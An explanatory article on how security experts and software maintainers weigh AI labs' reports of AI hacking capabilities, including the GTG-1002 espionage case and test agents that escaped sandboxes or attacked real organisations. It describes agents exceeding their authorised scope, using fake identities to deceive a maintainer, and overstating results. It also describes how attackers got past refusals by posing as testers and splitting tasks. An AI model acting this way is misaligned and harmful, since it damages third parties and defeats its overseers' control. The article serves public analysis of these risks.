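# How security professionals, game developers and other engineers judge claims of dangerous AI capabilities

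## What do AI labs report, and who outside AI judges the reports?

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish reports on the dangers of their own models. In 2025 and 2026, many of these reports were about hacking. Anthropic described a suspected state espionage campaign that used its model Claude. OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, then reported incidents of their own.

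Many of the people who can check claims of dangerous AI capabilities work outside AI research. Security professionals know what a break-in normally takes, and software maintainers decide every week whether to trust a stranger's code. They have disagreed about the labs' reports, both with one another and with AI safety researchers, partly because readers of the same report answer different questions about it.

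### The vocabulary

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to take many steps towards a goal on its own. An agent asked to speed up a slow website might read the server's logs, change a setting, measure the result and try another setting.

Testers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the program from affecting other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of a virtual computer in the cloud on which a model edits a PowerPoint file. Any damage the model does should be limited to that disposable machine.

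An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. For example, a shop's login page might have a flaw that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the customer database. The exploit is the exact text a stranger could type to get in. Developing an exploit is a separate job from finding the flaw, and many flaws never have one.

A zero-day is a software flaw that someone finds or uses before those who could fix it know about it. *Zero-Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, covers attacks on any "previously unknown hardware, firmware, or software vulnerability". The models that reached Hugging Face escaped their sandbox through a zero-day in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and OpenAI (2026) later told the vendor about the flaw. A factory password that nobody changed is not a zero-day, because its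 owner could have fixed it at any time. Security readers care a lot about this difference because a zero-day usually takes research to find, while trying a factory password takes a minute.

Capture the flag is a hacking exercise scored by whether the player retrieves a hidden piece of text, called the flag. A beginner's exercise might hide the flag in the administrator's account of a practice web shop. Human hackers train on these exercises, and AI labs use them to test models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the model is given a fictional scenario and must break into another machine on the network to retrieve the flag, using any method.

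### Four kinds of report

A system card is the document that a lab publishes when it releases a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. It covers seven areas, from cyber capability to the model's welfare, and Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The card assesses the model's skill and conduct separately. Anthropic rates the model as the best at hacking of any it has released, and raises its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the summer's incidents.

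That last fact limits what an outsider can verify. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, covers the preceding models. It found that some headline results depended on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or configurations that the public cannot use, and that other labs' cards had similar gaps. The cards also change after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had six logged revisions within four weeks. One corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, and another added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Launch announcements are usually more positive than the cards. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security vendor Socket, pointed out that OpenAI's announcement omitted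 unfavourable outside findings that the card included.

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They can do this in a system card. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

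Threat reports describe how people misuse a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including one in which an espionage operator's AI agents rebuilt their malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so the report shows what some attackers have managed to do, but not how often. The lab holds the conversation logs, so outsiders depend on what it shares, especially indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of an attack, such as an address or file fingerprint, that others can search for in their own systems.

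An incident disclosure describes something that went wrong. In the summer 2026 cases, this happened during a lab's or institute's own testing. Early versions tend to be incomplete. OpenAI published preliminary findings on Hugging Face on 21 July, added updates on 28 and 29 July, and released its full technical report on 26 August. Their numbers also need careful reading. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to a real organisation's systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 10 runs out of 122 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's rate is roughly two thousand times Anthropic's, but AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and included failed attempts in its count, whereas Anthropic was looking for cases in which the model got in.

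The California law does little to fill gaps in such accounts. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test built to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests. A hack that only exposed a company's data would usually fall outside the definition, so the lab would decide whether to publish an account of it.

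Benchmark results are scores on a fixed set of tasks, and they often appear in system cards. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reported that the success rate of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Irregular, a company that tests models for the labs, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on evading detection. A test can't measure further improvement once a model scores 100%. Irregular also recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one that its owners had thoroughly secured, which the perfect scores alone don't show.

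### Five questions to ask of any report

In an invented incident, a lab tells an agent to break into a practice web shop and retrieve the flag. The lab also tells the agent in the prompt that there is no internet access, but somebody has left the connection open. After two hours of failure, the agent finds a real garden-supplies shop with a similar name, logs in with the password "admin" and copies 300 customer addresses while looking for the flag. An engineer notices the next morning.

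"The AI hacked a shop" is true of this case and tells an expert almost nothing. Five narrower questions tell more.

| Question | In plain words | Answer for the garden shop |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Could the model do it? | It could guess a factory password. It failed at the harder job of breaking into the practice shop. |
| Autonomy | How much did it do without people? | Every step after the prompt. People chose the goal and the tools, and left it running overnight. |
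| Propensity | Did it go beyond its instructions? | It attacked a shop outside the exercise. It may have taken that shop for part of the exercise. |
| Containment | Which barriers failed? | The open connection, the lack of live monitoring, and the shop's own password. |
| Trend | What follows for future models? | Very little, from one run of one model. |

The answers can change independently. If the connection had been closed and the agent had found a zero-day to open it, the agent would have shown far greater capability, and the testers would look less careless. If an engineer had approved each command, the agent would have shown almost no autonomy, though the break-in would have been just as easy. If the agent had reasoned in the log that this was a real business and then logged in anyway, its propensity would be far more worrying, but its skill would be the same.

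The better disclosures already separate some of these questions. Anthropic reported that Claude had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords (capability), that a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left internet access open (containment), and that it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own (propensity). It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. Only the newest of the three models involved stopped after recognising that its target was real, but Anthropic was cautious about inferring a trend, noting that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. AISI, by contrast, stressed that no agent had escaped its sandbox but called the conduct, which included inventing fake identities to deceive a real person, more severe than it had anticipated.

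OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Both conditions combine capability with autonomy, so an equally skilled model that needed a person to steer it would not qualify. Neither condition concerns propensity, so OpenAI did not contradict itself when it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and also reported that Astra kept within its authorised scope better than its predecessor. A penetration tester would want to know whether OpenAI's "hardened" means the same as Irregular's "fully hardened" before accepting the label.

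Press coverage is most often unclear about whether a model escaped containment or was given internet access. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, from August 2026, opened by giving the impression that every frontier model had broken free of its constraints. Three days later, ABC News' *'A concern to all': Should you worry about autonomous AI hacks?* (2026) pointed out that only OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test. In the other cases, the testers had given the models internet access, by design or by mistake. Some independent writers have made similar distinctions on their own. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, for example, separates what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what the victim confirmed.

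### The judges

An adjacent expert is skilled in a field relevant to a claim about AI, but not in the study of AI behaviour itself. Several occupations fit this definition, and the daily work of each makes some of the five questions easier to answer than others.

Penetration testers break into clients' systems, with permission, to find weak points before criminals do. They routinely see default passwords and forgotten servers, so a successful break-in does not impress them until they know how hard the target was. They also work within a written scope that lists the systems they may touch, and a human tester who goes outside it can lose the client or break the law. Incident responders reconstruct attacks from logs after they happen. They first ask for evidence they can check, such as indicators of compromise, and a report without any seems unfinished to them.

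Open-source maintainers look after software that anyone may use and modify, often as unpaid volunteers. They decide which changes proposed by strangers to accept. In the most serious case that AISI reported, an agent submitted malicious code to a public project and used fake identities to press for approval. A human maintainer, who was the last check on the code, refused it. Maintainers therefore receive messages and code from AI agents, and can judge whether a reported flaw or proposed fix is real.

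Game and puzzle designers regularly see players do things the rules allow but the designer never intended. When an AI gets a high score this way, researchers call it reward hacking. In OpenAI's example, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. A capture-the-flag exercise is also a designed puzzle, so game and puzzle designers tend to ask whether it had a fair solution and what unintended solutions its rules allowed.

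General software engineers build and run ordinary systems, and many now use AI agents at work. They know how easily a system can be misconfigured and how long the mistake can go unnoticed, which is useful for judging containment.

None of these jobs teaches how training shapes a model's behavior, or how a model would behave across a thousand runs rather than in the one that made the news. That knowledge matters most for judging what a model tends to do and how models are changing, so experts from adjacent fields may be guessing about those questions like anyone else.

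Three reactions to AISI's report differ in emphasis but can all be right about the facts. Schneier (2026), a security professional, focused on what the agents did, calling their actions "startling and amazing" in his post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The other two focused on the conditions in which people had placed the agents. Tris Simondsen, commenting on Schneier's post, rejected the word "rogue" and argued that the models were optimising what people had given them inside an underspecified environment. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a software engineer's note, describes the incident as AISI accidentally attacking other organisations while testing models with their safety filters off.

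These reactions are typical of the available evidence, which consists of press quotations, blog posts and comments rather than representative samples of a profession. Journalists call people who answer quickly and speak vividly, while an engineer who reads a disclosure, finds it roughly credible and goes back to work leaves no public record. Journalists also use the label "expert" broadly. ABC News quoted a policy lead at a safety non-profit and a professor of entrepreneurship, neither of whom breaks into or defends computer systems for a living.

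Many of the practitioners who get quoted sell security products. TechRadar quoted two experts, both from security vendors, and they disagreed. Nathaniel Jones of Darktrace treated the OpenAI incident as a serious warning that infrastructure must enforce an agent's limits, while Ilia Kolochenko of ImmuniWeb dismissed Anthropic's disclosure as an "unimpressive marketing move". A speaker's commercial interest is a reason to check their argument, but it does not predict which side they will take. Quotations like these show what individual practitioners think and why, but not what share of penetration testers or maintainers agrees.

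## Why did security professionals doubt the 2025 report of an AI-run espionage campaign?

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. Many security professionals doubted the report, mainly because Anthropic published almost nothing they could check. Some also argued that the models they used every day could not have done what Anthropic described. The complaint about evidence was fair, but the argument from everyday experience was much weaker, and later events have weakened it further.

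### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the full account. Anthropic's investigators noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as they went. They attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group they labelled GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

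The attack had six stages. Human operators first chose a target and persuaded Claude to take part by posing as employees of a security firm doing authorised tests. Claude then surveyed the target's systems. Next, it looked for flaws, wrote exploits for them, and used the exploits once an operator had approved. Inside the network, it collected passwords and other credentials and tried them on other machines. It then copied data and sorted it by intelligence value. Finally, it wrote up the attack so that another operator could take over. The group coordinated the attack with software it had built, which Anthropic calls a framework. The framework split the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless and passed them to several copies of Claude.

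Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic put the human contribution at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. It called the case the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its results to the attackers and sometimes made them up. For example, it offered passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

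### No indicators and no logs

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise and so gave defenders nothing to act on, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. An offensive security specialist known as djnn, quoted in The Stack, listed what a threat report normally includes: domain names, file fingerprints, the addresses behind phishing emails, the attackers' tools and advice for defenders. Anthropic had supplied none of the technical markers on that list. By contrast, the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier in its own report on suspected Chinese hackers who used language models.

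Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. Outsiders can't verify this, and private sharing doesn't help a small company without such an agreement. But the explanation is an ordinary one. The public report would lack indicators whether Anthropic had exaggerated or had shared them only privately, so their absence is weak evidence about whether the campaign happened.

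Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, carefully distinguished unproven claims from false ones in SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, which he wrote within a day of the announcement. He said technical indicators, statements from victims, confirmation by a government and analysis by independent researchers would raise his confidence, but their absence "doesn't invalidate the claims". Other critics quickly went from saying Anthropic had not shown its claims were true to saying they were false. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

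Even a full set of indicators would not have settled the most disputed claim. A bank could use a network address to detect GTG-1002 in its systems, but not to determine whether Claude or a person chose the next command. That requires logs, which Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked to see. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but also wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up beyond what standard tools could do, where the model had hallucinated and how often people had intervened. Anthropic had estimated the number of interventions and described some typical errors, but it had not published an error rate or a transcript.

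Complete logs could identify victims and show imitators which prompts worked. These risks are a good reason to withhold some of the logs, but a weaker reason to withhold even a redacted record of one break-in with the operators' messages marked.

Outsiders also had to take the attribution to China largely on trust. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and said that the operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He also said that he could not disclose everything. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model over a private one, and guessed that they wanted to be noticed. Her question about motive is reasonable, but people choose convenient tools for many reasons, so the choice of model is weak evidence against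 the technical account.

### 80 to 90% of what?

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* pointed out that Anthropic's full report had Claude performing 80 to 90% of "tactical operations", while its shorter post applied the same figure to "the campaign". A campaign also includes choosing the targets and building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that the framework was the hardest part of the system and took intensive human work.

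Claude's share of the work depends heavily on how it is measured. Anthropic gave timings for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

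| Measure | Claude's share |
|---|---|
| Working time in the two examples | About 86 to 99% |
| "Tactical" work, by Anthropic's estimate | 80 to 90% |
| Decisions to start exploiting a target or to take its data | None |
| Building the framework | No figure, but people led the work |

Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests to Claude. Several requests per second is too fast for a person typing, so software was sending them. But a simple script can also work that fast, so the pace does not show how much judgement Claude exercised. Anthropic's post also first gave the pace as "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. By then Bell had repeated the wrong figure and wondered how the attackers could afford it.

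The underlying dispute is about the difference between automation and autonomy. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) examined this difference using XBOW, an AI system that looks for security flaws. XBOW had reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. XBOW's makers called it "fully autonomous" and said it needed no human input, but their security team had reviewed all 1,060 of its findings before submitting them.

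Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist whose company develops a competing system, defines automation as carrying out predefined tasks and autonomy as adapting to situations the designers did not program for. His scale runs from Level 0, where a person works without any tools, to Level 5, where the system handles every security task in all conditions without human help. At Level 3, a system can run a complete attack in a well-defined setting but needs people to validate its results and deal with unusual cases. He knew of no system at Level 5, and a system does not qualify for that level if a person can veto its actions. He puts any system that requires human approvals at Level 3 at most.

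By that rule, GTG-1002's operation was at most Level 3, no matter how many hours Claude worked alone. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, reached a similar conclusion in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, where she doubted the 90% figure and called the case "advanced automation".

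However, the rule combines two criteria, adaptation and independence from human control, and the campaign met only the first. Claude adapted in a way a fixed script can't, by writing exploits for flaws it had just found, but people approved each major step. People who accept these facts can still disagree about whether the campaign was largely autonomous, depending on which criterion they care about.

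The scale also leaves out how much labour an attacker saves, which matters to defenders in practice. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. He agreed that it still needed a human operator, and said this was why Anthropic had not called it fully automatic. An operator who can do the work of ten people is more dangerous, even if that operator approves every attack. Anthropic's percentage was badly defined, but the critics did not show that it was wrong on the narrower measure.

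### Familiar tools

Beaumont also complained that the attackers' techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Bob Rudis of GreyNoise Intelligence, a company that monitors internet attacks, argued that AI had sped up the work for a tiny fraction of attackers and probably lowered their labour costs, but had not meaningfully changed the threat.

Anthropic itself reported that the group had relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools, and that its custom software connected those tools without doing anything new with them. The disagreement was about whether an old technique becomes more dangerous when AI can do the work more cheaply. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, thought it did. He called the attacks "trivial" but was alarmed that the AI had largely coordinated them itself.

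Card, perhaps unintentionally, gave a good argument for Wilkes's side. Mocking the excitement about AI, he complained that most organisations can't get their staff to use decent passwords or patch the servers they know about, so attackers already get in with simple scripts. If simple attacks still work on most organisations, a system that can run them on many organisations at once is a serious problem, and existing detections protect only the organisations that use them.

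The low success rate is better evidence that the danger was limited. Bell worked out that "a handful" of 30 targets meant roughly 10 to 17%, and noted that this could reflect either good defences or a weak attack. Anthropic didn't report how often skilled human teams break into similar targets, which we would need to know to decide between the two explanations.

### "I can't get this from the model, so they couldn't"

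Tentler's best-known objection came from his own use of AI. He refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", a remark that TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeated. He asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time while everyone else got flattery, refusals and hallucinations.

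This misreads Anthropic's figure, which estimated how much of the work Claude did, not how often it did it correctly. An assistant can write 90% of a company's letters and get many of them wrong. GTG-1002, the group behind the campaign, did have to deal with Claude's hallucinations, and it failed against most of its targets. It got around Claude's refusals by posing as a security firm and hiding the purpose of each small task.

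Tentler's experience would be stronger evidence if he had built a comparable framework, put similar effort into it and failed. A practitioner who uses a chatbot or coding assistant in the normal way learns how reliable it is in normal use, but learns little about what a well-resourced team can get from it with custom software and people to check the output. Penetration testers also need more accuracy than attackers, because they must give the client an accurate account of every system in scope, while an attacker can discard a hundred false leads and succeed with one working password.

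Others could already do such things. Earlier in 2025, NYU researchers had built a similar framework that automated large parts of a ransomware attack, as CyberScoop noted, and XBOW had reached the top of the HackerOne leaderboard with its findings.

Practitioners had some reason to be suspicious. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, had claimed that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that in Clinton's example the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix. That earlier claim justifies asking Anthropic for stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that a different model failed to do what Anthropic reported in 2025.

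### The withdrawn ransomware paper

Some of the same critics had just been proved right about another claim. Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, MIT's Sloan business school took down a working paper on ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) had attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks, 2,272 out of 2,811, to groups that use AI. Its subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", presented the attacks themselves as driven by AI.

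The method can't support either statement. The authors labelled whole groups as AI-enabled and then counted every attack those groups had made, whether or not AI had played any part in it. The 2,272 is the total number of attacks by eight groups in 2024, of which LockBit made the most, with 815.

The paper gives 2,811 as the number of all recorded ransomware events, but the 2024 figures in its table of ten "AI associated" groups also add up to exactly 2,811. The calculation therefore seems to compare eight of those groups with all ten, which adds only Play and Medusa, and to leave out every other ransomware group.

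Beaumont called the paper "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He monitored many of the groups and knew of no evidence that they used AI as the paper described. He also objected to the inclusion of Emotet, malware that had been defunct for years. The paper credited Emotet with "AI-like features" for guessing weak passwords and scanning for badly configured systems, which ordinary malware has long done.

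MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note that it was "being updated". It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, as Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reported. Michael Siegel, the lead author, then summarized the paper in much more modest claims that don't depend on the 80% figure: AI use in ransomware was increasing, someone should find a way to measure it, and companies could prepare.

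Some of the trade press had accepted the figure without checking it. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) assured readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical". *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* pointed out that TechRadar had also repeated the claim before reporting the paper's collapse.

Beaumont was in a much better position to judge this paper than to judge Anthropic's report. He responds to cyber incidents for a living, so he could compare the paper with what incident responders find, which is mostly stolen passwords and unpatched devices. The paper also included its counts, so anyone could add them up. In the GTG-1002 case, the decisive evidence was in Anthropic's logs and the victims' networks. Someone who knew how attacks usually happen might find the story unlikely, but could not tell from that what the logs contained.

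### Which doubts later events weakened

Later evidence has weakened Tentler's doubt the most. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic said that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that anyone could now download similar frameworks. In one case, an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data for extortion, collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is further evidence from a different lab.

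Rudis's view that AI helped only a tiny fraction of attackers also looks weaker, although a report of hand-picked cases can't show what the fraction is. The argument that coordination matters more than new techniques has gained some support, though that support comes from Anthropic's analysis of its own data. The company studied 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that coordination had replaced technical skill as the difference between high-risk and low-risk attackers.

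Anthropic has also published more of what its critics asked for. The September report includes indicators of compromise and snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. One of its cases, a Russian espionage operation, used a method of theft and malware delivery that Microsoft had independently described in July 2026. That overlap is better evidence that the operation took place than it is for any estimate of how much of the work AI did.

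These later cases make the GTG-1002 account more plausible, but they can't confirm its details or show who the victims were, who was behind the campaign, or how Anthropic arrived at 80 to 90%. The objection to calling such attacks fully autonomous has held up best, since people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data in the 2026 cases.

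## Which evidence convinced engineers that AI can find and exploit software flaws?

Most of the engineers who changed their minds in public did so after AI tools found real flaws in code they knew well. The people who maintain a program can check whether a reported flaw exists, whereas critics of the GTG-1002 report had no indicators to check. Benchmark scores and the labs' own accounts seem to have persuaded far fewer people. By late 2026, some of those who had complained loudest about false AI reports accepted that AI finds many real flaws, and were arguing about how serious those flaws are.

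### How a claimed flaw becomes a confirmed one

A free program called curl, which transfers data over the internet, runs in phones, cars and game consoles. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about AI flaw reports since they were a nuisance. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, and the posts around it, describes how the project handles a report:

1. Someone submits a report, often with a reproducer, which is a small program or set of steps that triggers the fault.
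2. The maintainers decide whether it describes a vulnerability (a fault an attacker could use), an ordinary bug or no fault at all.
3. They rate each vulnerability as low, medium, high or critical.
4. They write a fix, or correct the one the reporter proposed.
5. They give the vulnerability a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of known flaws, and write an advisory listing the affected versions.
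6. They publish the catalogue entry when they release the first version with the fix.

Anyone can then run the reproducer against the old and new versions to check whether the fault is gone. Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public from the start, so outsiders can also dispute the maintainers' decisions.

Maintainers have little reason to be lenient when confirming flaws, because every confirmed flaw makes work for them. They also can't simply reject real ones, since a reporter can appeal and get a CVE number from someone else. But a confirmed flaw doesn't show how much of the search a person did.

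### Heelan's hundred runs

In May 2025, Sean Heelan, who had spotted the apparently invented flaw in Anthropic's 2024 example, tested OpenAI's o3 model on the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network (Heelan, 2025, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*). He began with a flaw he had already found by hand. He gave o3 the roughly 3,300 lines of code needed to understand it, told it what type of flaw to look for, and repeated the request 100 times.

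o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, saw nothing wrong in 66 and produced 28 false reports. (These add up to 102, which Heelan doesn't explain.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 runs out of 100, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw only once in 100 runs. But one of the other reports described a similar flaw that he had not known about. He put the ratio of real findings to false ones at about 1 to 50.

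Even a hit rate of 8% can be enough to find a flaw, because anyone can run a model again. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one hit in 100 runs is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. At 1% per run, it is still about 63%. The main drawback is that somebody has to sort the real findings from the false ones.

Heelan wrote that he felt his "expectations shift" as he read the new report, which also showed him that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate. A commenter objected that language models only predict text and understand nothing about code. Heelan replied that he was making no claim about understanding, and that a tool could produce 99% nonsense and still be useful if something filtered it out. His experiment is good evidence of capability, but it shows little autonomy, since he chose the code and read the results himself.

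### From slop to "high-quality chaos"

Stenberg had the opposite experience that month. He said in May 2025, in a statement later reposted by the forum user Artwork, that curl had yet to receive one valid security report made with AI help. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop (worthless machine-written reports) and that only about 5% of all submissions described genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours.

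The first accurate AI-assisted report came from Google's Big Sleep team on 11 August 2025, though Stenberg could not tell how much of the work people had done. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, mostly found with the AI tool ZeroPath. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI security analysis, sent others. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) was surprised by the findings because curl already ran six conventional checking tools and dealt with every warning they gave. One AI finding was a memory leak that had been plainly visible in the code for over a decade.

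Stenberg still called the tools "more evolution than revolution", but added that he might be speaking too early. In *Daniel's week* of 13 December, Stenberg (2025) reported that AI tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities curl was about to announce, while two of that week's six reports were plainly slop. AI was producing both the real findings and the slop, depending on who used it and how.

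Curl stopped receiving so many slop reports in the spring of 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported twice as many submissions as in 2025, and the share describing real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and Python, told him they saw the same trend. Curl's decision to stop paying for reports on 1 February, which removed one motive for sending junk, is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation. Stenberg guessed that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and by November it had confirmed 81.

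Linux kernel maintainers noticed the change at about the same time. In an interview quoted by Willison (2026) on 3 April, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a member of the kernel's security team, said that "the world switched" about a month earlier. He did not know why, but AI Beat's *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* (2026) reported that he thought either the tools had improved or more people had started looking. Willy Tarreau, another kernel maintainer, counted five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Most were sound, but many were duplicates, because researchers with similar tools found the same flaws.

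This evidence did not make Kroah-Hartman trust the labs' warnings. In his 2026 talk *LLMs and the kernel security process*, he said that the best models were still wrong a quarter of the time and advised his audience to "ignore the doom marketing". He also told them to fix the bugs they could find today and expect "a rough 18 months".

### Ptacek's forecast

Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living, predicted in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that within months, perhaps most high-impact vulnerability research would consist of pointing an agent at some code and asking for zero-days. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, dates the essay to 30 March and credits it to Thomas and Erin Ptacek.

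Ptacek argued that models have already learned huge amounts of source code and every documented type of flaw. An exploit either works or fails, so an agent can test its own attempts and keep trying indefinitely. He also thought that many ordinary systems, such as printers and hospital networks, had stayed safe partly because few experts bothered to attack them, whereas agents could attack everything.

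Much of Ptacek's evidence came from Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who described how Claude Opus 4.6 had found 500 validated high-severity flaws. Carlini's script had the model search a program many times, starting from a different file each time, and then check its own reports. Ptacek was relying partly on a lab employee's account, but he also spent a week consulting veteran researchers. None disagreed with the direction of his forecast, and some had run simple agents on their old targets and found serious flaws they had previously missed.

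They had reservations. One expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult even when flaws were easy to find, and another doubted that models could reproduce techniques nobody had written down. In print, Jericho, a vulnerability specialist, agreed with Ptacek, while The Reformed Analyst, in *Vulnerability research isn't cooked*, called the argument incomplete, given the current state of AI and the way security teams work.

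### What Anthropic published about Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. They described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video library FFmpeg. They also reported that Mythos had written a working exploit that gave a stranger on the network full control of a machine running FreeBSD, another operating system.

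The bigger change was in exploitation. Anthropic had earlier asked Opus 4.6 to turn patched Firefox flaws into exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about Mythos's ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

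Anthropic withheld the details of over 99% of the flaws because nobody had patched them yet. For some of them, it published hashes of the documents describing the flaws. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a document, and it changes if the document changes, so readers can later check that Anthropic has released the original version. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Until then, a hash proves that a document exists but not that the flaw described in it is real.

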